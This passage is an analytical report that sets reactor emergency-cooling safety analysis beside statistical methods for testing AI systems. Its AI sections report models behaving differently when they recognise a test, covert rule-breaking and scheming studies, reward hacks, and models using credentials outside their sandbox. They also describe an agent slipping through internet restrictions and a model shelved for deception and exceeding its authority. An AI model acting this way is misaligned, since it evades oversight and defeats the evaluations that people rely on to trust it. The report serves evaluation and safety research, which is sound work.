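The NRC considers this amount limited and does not expect it to threaten cooling of the core on a large scale. It is less sure about higher burnups. An expert panel was concerned that fragments might collect on spacer grids, the frames that hold the rods apart, and heat the cladding from outside while the fuel in the rods heats it from inside. The panel thought fairly simple bounding calculations could address the main consequences, but a detailed demonstration would need models and tests that do not yet exist.

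A margin of a few hundred degrees in calculated peak cladding temperature does not show whether loose fuel fragments can be cooled. It helps only by keeping the plant's power low enough that rods don't burst, since an unbroken rod cannot disperse fuel. In Kessler and Fader's realistic calculation, for example, the cladding stayed too cool to burst. The older conservative approach may therefore have protected some plants against dispersal decades before anyone knew about it. If an owner used BEPU to justify higher power, the plant would lose some of that protection even though the new calculation was more accurate.

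### Four laboratories, one heating rate

The FFRD tests also have a weakness, because their stylized temperature history does not match the conditions of a real LOCA. Armstrong and colleagues trace the high-burnup experiments at Halden, Oak Ridge and Studsvik, a Swedish laboratory, to earlier furnace tests at Argonne. The later programmes used a heating rate of 5°C (9°F) per second, taken from studies of cladding embrittlement.

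In the CSAU demonstration, the cladding temperature during blowdown peaked at 1272°F on average. At the test rate, cladding that starts at about 600°F would take around 75 seconds to reach that temperature. Blowdown lasts only tens of seconds, so a test at that rate cannot reproduce the early part of such an accident.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the tests may not apply fully to every LOCA. Slower heating could make some effects worse and others milder, so this doesn't mean that the tests understate dispersal. But it weakens the case for treating the results as independent confirmation, because laboratories that copy the same temperature history can show that a result is repeatable under those conditions but not that it would hold in a reactor. The issue is becoming more urgent because the US industry wants to raise burnup to about 75 GWd/t and enrichment to 10 percent.

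### The draft rule and the rod-rupture petition

In March 2016, NRC staff sent the Commission a draft final rule called 50.46c. It would have addressed hydrogen embrittlement, oxygen entering the cladding from its inner surface, and breakaway oxidation, and it would have applied to more kinds of fuel and cladding than the existing rule. The staff had decided in 2015 not to delay the rule for fuel fragmentation, relocation and dispersal (FFRD), because they saw "no imminent safety concern" at operating reactors.

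The Commission returned the draft in April 2024, eight years later. It told the staff to take a risk-informed approach, which takes into account how likely each accident is. It also asked them to consider embrittlement together with FFRD and the treatment of large breaks, and to decide whether limits such as 2200°F belonged in the rule or in guidance.

The old criteria remained in force during those eight years, although research had shown that they might not always keep cladding ductile. The agency relied on a plant-by-plant assessment that its staff had completed in 2011 and updated every year. This was a reasonable temporary measure because it tested actual plants against the newer findings, but it meant that meeting the written limits was no longer enough to show the cladding would stay ductile.

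In August 2022, Ralph O. Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the number of ruptured rods. He proposed 1 percent of rods for a small break and 10 percent for a large one. He argued that the existing limits do not prevent dispersal and that calculations of temperature and oxidation inside a burst region are very uncertain. He also thought that current codes could predict ruptures accurately enough.

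The NRC agreed that the existing limits do not prevent dispersal from ballooned rods, but denied the petition in July 2025. It said Meyer had not shown that the 1 and 10 percent figures would keep a core coolable, or how they would prevent brittle cladding from shattering. He had cited German rules, but their rupture limits concern the release of radioactive material, and Germany also limits cladding temperature and oxidation. The fuel vendor Framatome pointed out that a count across the whole core makes little sense when only highly irradiated rods are likely to disperse fuel. Formally, the agency denied the petition because it had chosen a risk-informed approach instead of fixed limits of this kind.

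The NRC was right to keep the embrittlement limits, because a count of ballooned rods does not measure brittleness. A 10 percent limit is not obviously safe either. In a core with 50,000 rods, it would allow 5,000 to rupture, and a cluster of ruptures would be worse than the same number spread out. These objections apply to Meyer's numbers and to his plan to remove the other limits, but there is still a good case for adding a separate limit on ruptures among highly irradiated rods, if research can establish one.

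### The fuel provisions of the July 2026 proposal

The July 2026 proposal deals with dispersal mainly by changing how owners analyse the largest breaks. Owners could choose to follow a new rule, 50.46a, instead of the present one. The new rule would divide breaks at a transition size. For existing pressurized water reactors, this is generally the size of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop, which typically has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. The main loop pipes are about 30 inches across.

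The NRC based the transition size on expert estimates of the break size expected about once in 100,000 reactor-years, then increased it to allow for uncertainty and for pipes more prone to failure. It recently checked those estimates, which were almost 20 years old, against newer operating experience and calculations of how pipes crack. The results suggested the original estimates were still cautious. Each plant would have to show that the transition size applies to it and inspect a sample of the welds in its larger pipes.

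The present standard would still apply to breaks up to the transition size, including the requirement that a realistic analysis show a 95 percent probability of meeting the criteria. Larger breaks would become beyond-design-basis accidents. An owner would still have to show that the plant could cope with them, but could use a nominal calculation without an added allowance for uncertainty. The analyst would not have to assume a failed component or a loss of outside power, and could count on some equipment that is not safety-grade.

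The NRC expects these changes to eliminate or greatly reduce the dispersal that owners calculate. However, the calculated dispersal can fall to zero without any change to the plant. For example, if rods burst at 1400°F, the average peak of 1272°F in the CSAU blowdown results is too low to burst the hottest rod, so a nominal calculation predicts no dispersal. But with a standard deviation of 173°F, the peak would exceed 1400°F in about 23 percent of such accidents. The real figure for highly irradiated rods might be much lower, because they usually run cooler than the hottest rod, but a nominal calculation would not show it.

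The NRC argues that this is acceptable because it would be rare. If a large break happened once in 100,000 reactor-years and 23 percent of those breaks burst a rod, a rod would burst in such an accident about once in 430,000 reactor-years, and only some of those accidents would threaten cooling. This is a reasonable basis for deciding how much protection to require, but it is not evidence that the fuel would stay in the rods.

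Owners could also use the new analysis to justify higher power, longer fuel use or slower-starting emergency equipment. They would have to show that any increase in overall risk was small and that enough safety margin and defence in depth remained. Even so, a power increase would make rods more likely to burst. Owners should therefore repeat the dispersal calculation with uncertainty included before using the margin, even if the rule requires only a nominal result.

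The proposal would also change what counts as a coolable core. Since 1973, regulators had aimed to keep pellets inside the cladding and rods inside their bundles. Under 50.46a, an owner could instead show that dispersed fuel would stay coolable wherever it ended up. For the largest breaks, the NRC might accept some brittle rod failures if the owner could show that the core as a whole kept its arrangement. Both options require evidence about loose fuel, and that evidence is still scarce.

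The numerical limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen would move from the rule into guidance for plants that adopt 50.46a. The NRC could then change them more easily when research produced another unexpected result, and owners of new fuel types would not need exemptions. But guidance does not bind owners the way a rule does, so they could also argue for less strict limits. One useful safeguard in the proposal is that the NRC could restrict a reactor's operation if its analysis no longer met the requirements, for example because a new phenomenon had been discovered after the agency approved the method.

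Plants that stay with the existing rule would keep the 17 percent limit, and the NRC would continue to check them each year. The agency would decide later whether they needed new requirements, depending partly on how many owners had adopted 50.46a. According to Patel, the NRC's chairman told reporters in July that the Commission might review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

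## What a few dozen AI test runs can establish

The 95/95 tolerance limit works for any test whose runs are random and independent, so an AI developer can use it too. If a model completes 59 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the developer can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's failure rate on that kind of task is below 5 percent.

To support a failure rate below r, the developer needs n clean runs such that

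(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n = 3/r

| Failure rate supported, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Failures per day at that rate, in 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 | 50,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1 |

Allowing for even one failure increases the number of runs needed. A developer who wants to allow for one failure and still support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 has to plan about 4,740 runs from the start.

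### Why 5 percent means something different for a reactor

In a reactor analysis, the 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit applies only after a large pipe break, so in the earlier example an accident exceeds the limit once in two million reactor-years. A deployed model can fail in any conversation, so at a million conversations a day, a 5 percent failure rate means 50,000 failures a day.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say that language models receive billions of queries a day. They calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a query would give an average of one a day if it received a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, because some days would have none and others several.

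Most bad answers do far less damage than a reactor core that can't be cooled, so a developer might reasonably accept a thousand minor errors a day. But if a single failure could be as serious as a reactor accident, the model would have to match the reactor's rate of one in two million years. At a million conversations a day, that is one failure in about 730 trillion conversations. No developer can show a rate that low by counting test runs without a failure, so the safety case for the gravest failures has to include other evidence.

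Some AI failures do need a rare trigger, which makes them more like the reactor case. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains a request for help with a weapon, and the model complies with 5 percent of these requests. At a million conversations a day, it would comply about once in 200 days. But people can try again, which weakens the comparison. Someone who sends 14 such requests has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once if each has an independent 5 percent chance.

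### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack computer networks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

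The exact 95 percent interval for such a result contains every success rate that is plausible given the result. For 3 completions in 10 runs, the upper end of the interval is 65 percent, because a true rate of 65 percent would produce three or fewer completions only 2.5 percent of the time.

| Model | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
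| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

These results do not show that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack. If both versions had the same ability, nine completions in 20 attempts would split six to three or more unevenly about 37 percent of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one could not complete it.

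Ten attempts are much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. A single completion proves that the model can carry out the attack under the test conditions. If all ten attempts had failed, the success rate could still have been as high as 26 percent. Even at 7 percent per attempt, the low end of the April interval, an attacker would have about a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

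Counting the steps completed gives more information than recording a pass or fail. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But even a narrower interval would only describe performance on an undefended network. AISI noted that its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and that it could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

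### Long tasks and repeated runs

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to results from more than a hundred tasks. When it added results for an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

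AISI has the same difficulty with its own estimates for cyber tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If these six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the result would support only the claim that the model can complete more than 61 percent of such tasks. AISI reports horizons at 80 percent reliability, and showing that level for tasks of this length would require completing 14 different tasks without a failure. Its upper limits on the horizons of its newest models are very high because there are too few failures to locate the point where their reliability begins to fall.

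METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because doing so would require many more tasks. Showing 99 percent reliability at a given task length would take 299 different tasks without a failure.

Repeating the same tasks is no substitute. METR runs each task six times, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model's first result on a task therefore says a lot about its next five. If runs on the same task have correlation ρ, and the tester does m runs on each task, then

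equivalent number of independent runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance on each of the tasks with mixed results, then ρ is two-thirds, and 60 runs on ten tasks provide only about as much information as 14 independent runs. Similarly, a reactor engineer who repeated one calculation 59 times with the same inputs would get the same temperature every time. A developer who wants to rely on 59 runs should use 59 independently chosen prompts.

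### Prompts that represent real use

A test without failures gives no evidence about how the model handles prompts unlike those in the test. Developers often write test prompts by hand or choose ones that have caused trouble before, so the results do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to sample ordinary use directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

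The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method got the direction right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did not clearly beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

A statistical interval can miss the real rate by a wide margin when the test differs from real use. The worst error Williams and colleagues made was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Seeing two cases in 100,000 simulated conversations would have given a 95 percent upper limit of about 6 per 100,000, still far below the real rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and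 real environments, which running more conversations in the same simulation would not have corrected.

Sample size matters again for very rare failures. The team set a detection threshold of about 0.003 percent for new kinds of misbehaviour, roughly the lowest rate that 100,000 conversations without such misbehaviour could rule out. They concede that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Even if the grader recognized the failure, the chance of catching it would be about 10 percent.

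Grader errors also weaken the claim. If a grader misses one failure in five, 59 runs that look clean support the claim that the true failure rate is below 6.25 percent, instead of 5 percent. This correction is small if the grader misses failures at random, but it could be much larger if the model hides its misbehaviour well.

### Changing models and selective reruns

AI developers need to freeze the model they test, as the CSAU group froze its reactor code, because further training can change a model's failure rate. AISI warned that its estimates could change meaningfully for later versions of the same model. Conditions also change after release, and Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this.

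A developer who finds a failure, retrains the model and repeats the same 59 prompts no longer has a random sample. The retraining may have fixed only the prompt that failed. Harold Lewis made the same objection to reactor codes that developers had adjusted to fit their experiments. The remedy is a new set of prompts that nobody used in the retraining.

Some reruns are unavoidable. METR says its test systems often break and it sometimes has to repair the tasks. Its staff also check for reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work properly, and revise some scores by hand. These corrections can make the results more accurate, but can also introduce bias if testers look harder for faults after surprising results than after expected ones. As with crashed reactor calculations, testers should decide in advance which runs they will repeat, and report how many they repeated.

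### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a reactor, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might secretly pursue their own goals, worked with OpenAI on training that discourages covert rule-breaking. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that this training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent of tests. The share of tests in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent.

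The researchers also changed the statements about evaluation in o3's reasoning and found that o3 was less likely to take covert actions when it was led to believe it was being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from recognizing the test. Explicit mentions of testing rose too little to account for most of the improvement, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In a separate OpenAI training run without safety training, explicit mentions rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent, so awareness of testing can also grow as a by-product of making models more capable.

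This can be treated as a sampling problem. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share s of tests and otherwise fails at rate f, then

failure rate seen in testing = (1 − s) × f

| Share of tests recognized | Upper limit on f after 59 clean runs | Clean runs needed to show f is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 5.1% | 60 |
| 20.6% | 6.3% | 74 |
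| 98.9% | None | about 5,400 |
| 100% | None | No number is enough |

At the levels of awareness that Apollo Research measured, the correction is small. But Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify full transcripts, labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted during a task, so the 98.9 percent row is probably too pessimistic for GPT-5.2. In alignment tests, it explicitly reasoned 1.2 to 26.8 percent of the time that it was being evaluated. The share of tests it notices during a task probably lies between these measures, and nobody can make the correction precisely without knowing that share.

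Making tests more realistic helps more than running more of them. Because the simulated deployments used prompts from real users, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. This method is better suited to testing for ordinary misbehaviour than to testing dangerous situations that seldom appear in past conversations.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

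With *n* runs, Wilks' formula gives no information about failures much rarer than one in *n*. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, can estimate how likely rarer failures are if the highest observed values follow a regular pattern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives a risk estimate even for a prompt that has not yet caused a failure. They convert it to a score:

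ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for the riskiest prompts

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since the riskiest of n prompts should be near the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The original paper has the wrong sign on b in this last formula. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form.

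Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two-thirds, so −log p falls from 13.8 for 100 prompts to 9.2 for 1,000, 6.1 for 10,000 and 4.1 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore cause the failure about 1.7 percent of the time, even though no tested prompt was nearly that risky.

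Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution.

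The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities and would make little practical difference. But a developer could not tell beforehand which forecasts would be badly wrong, and the method gave no uncertainty range.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. They think the method could handle larger deployments, but they did not test this.

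Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. One possible cause of such errors is that the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind that almost always causes a failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1 percent chance of including one, while a day with a million conversations would include about ten. The line fitted to the other prompts would not account for these failures.

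One proposed solution is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line used to forecast them. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare kinds of prompt that the small test sets usually missed, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement for a kind of prompt that nobody has collected.

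### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Other researchers try to measure rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

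If the original model is a thousandth as likely as the unsafe one to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

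They also showed why one answer per prompt reveals little about that prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests. Ordinary rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is poor evidence about another.

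Importance sampling needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This objection is stronger for models that can act on other computer systems than for models that only write text.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages, using only a model's answers. For instance, the program might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts and keep the top tenth again. If 30 percent of the answers to the next group of prompts exceed the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but only for excessive length and repetition.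 The prompts also come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often users would see the problem.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to sample unusual answers, tested mainly on the readability of simple stories. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding its more precise estimates for individual rare events into the extreme-value forecast. This would reduce the error in each point on the fitted line, but the forecast would still miss any kind of prompt absent from the test.

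## Bounding and best-estimate arguments for AI systems

A developer who cannot show a very low failure rate by testing can instead make a bounding argument, giving each unknown an unfavourable value and trying to show that the safeguards would still be enough. In a best-estimate argument, a developer measures how often the system fails, allows for uncertainty and compares the result with a limit.

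Either argument can form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases a "north star" for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power. The closer parallels drawn below with Appendix K and BEPU go beyond OpenAI's general comparison and are this report's interpretation, which the developers may not share.

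### Treating a model as dangerous

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development.

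OpenAI applies a risk level to a model without waiting for proof. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk. The first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity followed in February 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. After further tests, it confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

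This precaution resembles the ECCS rule's assumption that the main pipe has already broken. The assumption determines what the safeguards must handle, but a bounding argument must also show that they can handle it. Classifying a model as Critical therefore completes only the first half of the argument.

Developers also use bounds to argue that a model is not dangerous enough to need more protection. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls one version of this argument "total inability" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI used a narrower version for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, placing the model below Critical partly because it could not complete autonomous attacks on well-defended targets in testing. This argument is much weaker than one that assumes the model is dangerous, because other people may elicit more capability from the model than the testers did. *On OpenAI's Preparedness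 Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, recommends allowing for this possibility when setting thresholds.

### Measured rates

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also included measurements. In tests designed to get round the models' restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In another set of tests, the models had very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot tell how low Astra's true rate is likely to be. With no attempts in 20 tests, it could still be 14 percent, and with none in 300 it could be 1 percent.

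Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a test count for a similar measurement. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5 in 39 percent. If the scenarios were independent, the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.2 is about 2.4 to 4.0 percent. The improvement on Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance, but the difference from Opus 5.5, whose rate was 3.3 percent, could be.

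### Five things BEPU relied on

Reactor owners could compare a measured uncertainty with a numerical limit of 2200°F, but AI developers mostly express acceptable risk in words. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

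OpenAI has since proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would be a proxy for danger, much as cladding temperature is a proxy for whether the core can be cooled. But the 2200°F limit came from experiments linking temperature to brittleness, and a perplexity limit would need similar evidence linking perplexity to harm. A regulator would also have to set the limit, since one that a developer can revise alone gives weak protection. OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

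Freezing the model is much easier, because a developer can keep a copy of the exact model it tested, but the tests and surrounding safeguards often change. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log for Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added new results. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI later adjusted what GPT-6.2 would refuse after finding that the model had become easier to trick. Such corrections are sensible, but results from before the adjustment no longer describe the released system.

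AI has no equivalent of the conservation laws in a reactor code, so nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from its training. But developers can test the actual model, whereas reactor engineers could not break a pipe in a working plant. Developers still have to validate that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and concluded that tests should match the kind and length of tasks in real use. Williams and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour is the closest thing to a code validation, and it covers ordinary failures much better than catastrophic ones.

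Developers do have tests at several scales. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it studied smaller ones. Extrapolating from smaller runs to larger ones is difficult. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment, and TRAC's error for ECCS bypass changed direction in full-size tests. Reactor researchers could build a full-size vessel without nuclear fuel, but an AI developer can get a full-size model only by doing the training run whose safety is in question.

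On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's six-person team will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

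OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities showed little progress, but outside testers got different results. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. This resembles the disagreement between teams in BEMUSE, although here the testers also used different tests. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's result would not know how much it depended on the choice of tests.

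AI developers can therefore freeze their models now, and they have begun independent checks and tests at different scales. They do not yet have an agreed numerical limit or a validated way to predict the most serious failures from tests. A best-estimate argument can work for frequent, recoverable failures, but it is not yet enough to show that a catastrophe is acceptably unlikely.

### What bounding does well, and how it fails

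A bounding argument needs no validated model of the AI system, so a developer can use it when the evidence is still poor. OpenAI applied Critical-level precautions to Astra based on a few days of preliminary results. If it had waited for confirmation, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls. Overestimating the danger is also the less serious error. It causes delays and extra expense, such as the 20 percent of additional computing that OpenAI estimated for its monitoring, while missing a danger could cause severe harm.

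Bounds on what a model can reach are especially useful because they don't depend on its intentions. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on sandboxes during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. If that barrier holds, it limits the damage from a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

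But an assumption intended as a bound may not be one. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Any safety argument that assumed the agent was offline would have been wrong, however pessimistic its other assumptions were. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

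Whether an assumption is conservative can also depend on its use, as with containment pressure in a LOCA analysis. Assuming that a model is very capable is pessimistic when the model is a possible attacker. The same assumption is optimistic when the model is a defender, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A developer who relies on a model for defence but also treats it as a possible attacker needs a high estimate of its ability to attack and a low estimate of its ability to defend.

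The Critical level is also weak as a bound because it sets a minimum capability but no maximum. A model far more capable than Astra would get the same classification, and safeguards that were adequate for Astra might not be adequate for it. Mowshowitz suggests adding a further level for cybersecurity. Even without one, a developer should state the highest capability its safeguards can handle. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI's safety-case guidelines rely on listing risks, which leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

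Competition can then use up whatever surplus the assumptions provide. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for the filters on Fable 5.1, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which may be true, because a more accurate filter can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through. But outsiders cannot distinguish such an improvement from a loss of real margin by the number of blocks alone. They would need to know the share of dangerous requests each version missed.

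Reactor owners competed under the same 2200°F limit. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A developer in that position has a strong reason to see extra safety margin as waste, so voluntary conservatism is likely to shrink just as models become more capable.

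### What measurement does well, and how it fails

Measurement lets a developer tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. If Anthropic had assumed that every model would leave its sandbox, it would not have discovered that the rate at which models did so fell from 39 to 3.1 percent. Measurements can justify stricter decisions as well as looser ones. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. A blanket assumption that all models are dangerous would not have distinguished it from its predecessor.

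They also show which safeguard is failing, so developers can improve it instead of restricting everything. Realistic reactor calculations have a similar advantage over Appendix K.

The first objection to measurement is that a model can recognize when it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude models, so the true improvement may be smaller than the measured fall to 3.1 percent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this awareness and setting levels at which it would block further progress. Such limits would help protect the quality of the evidence, although the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

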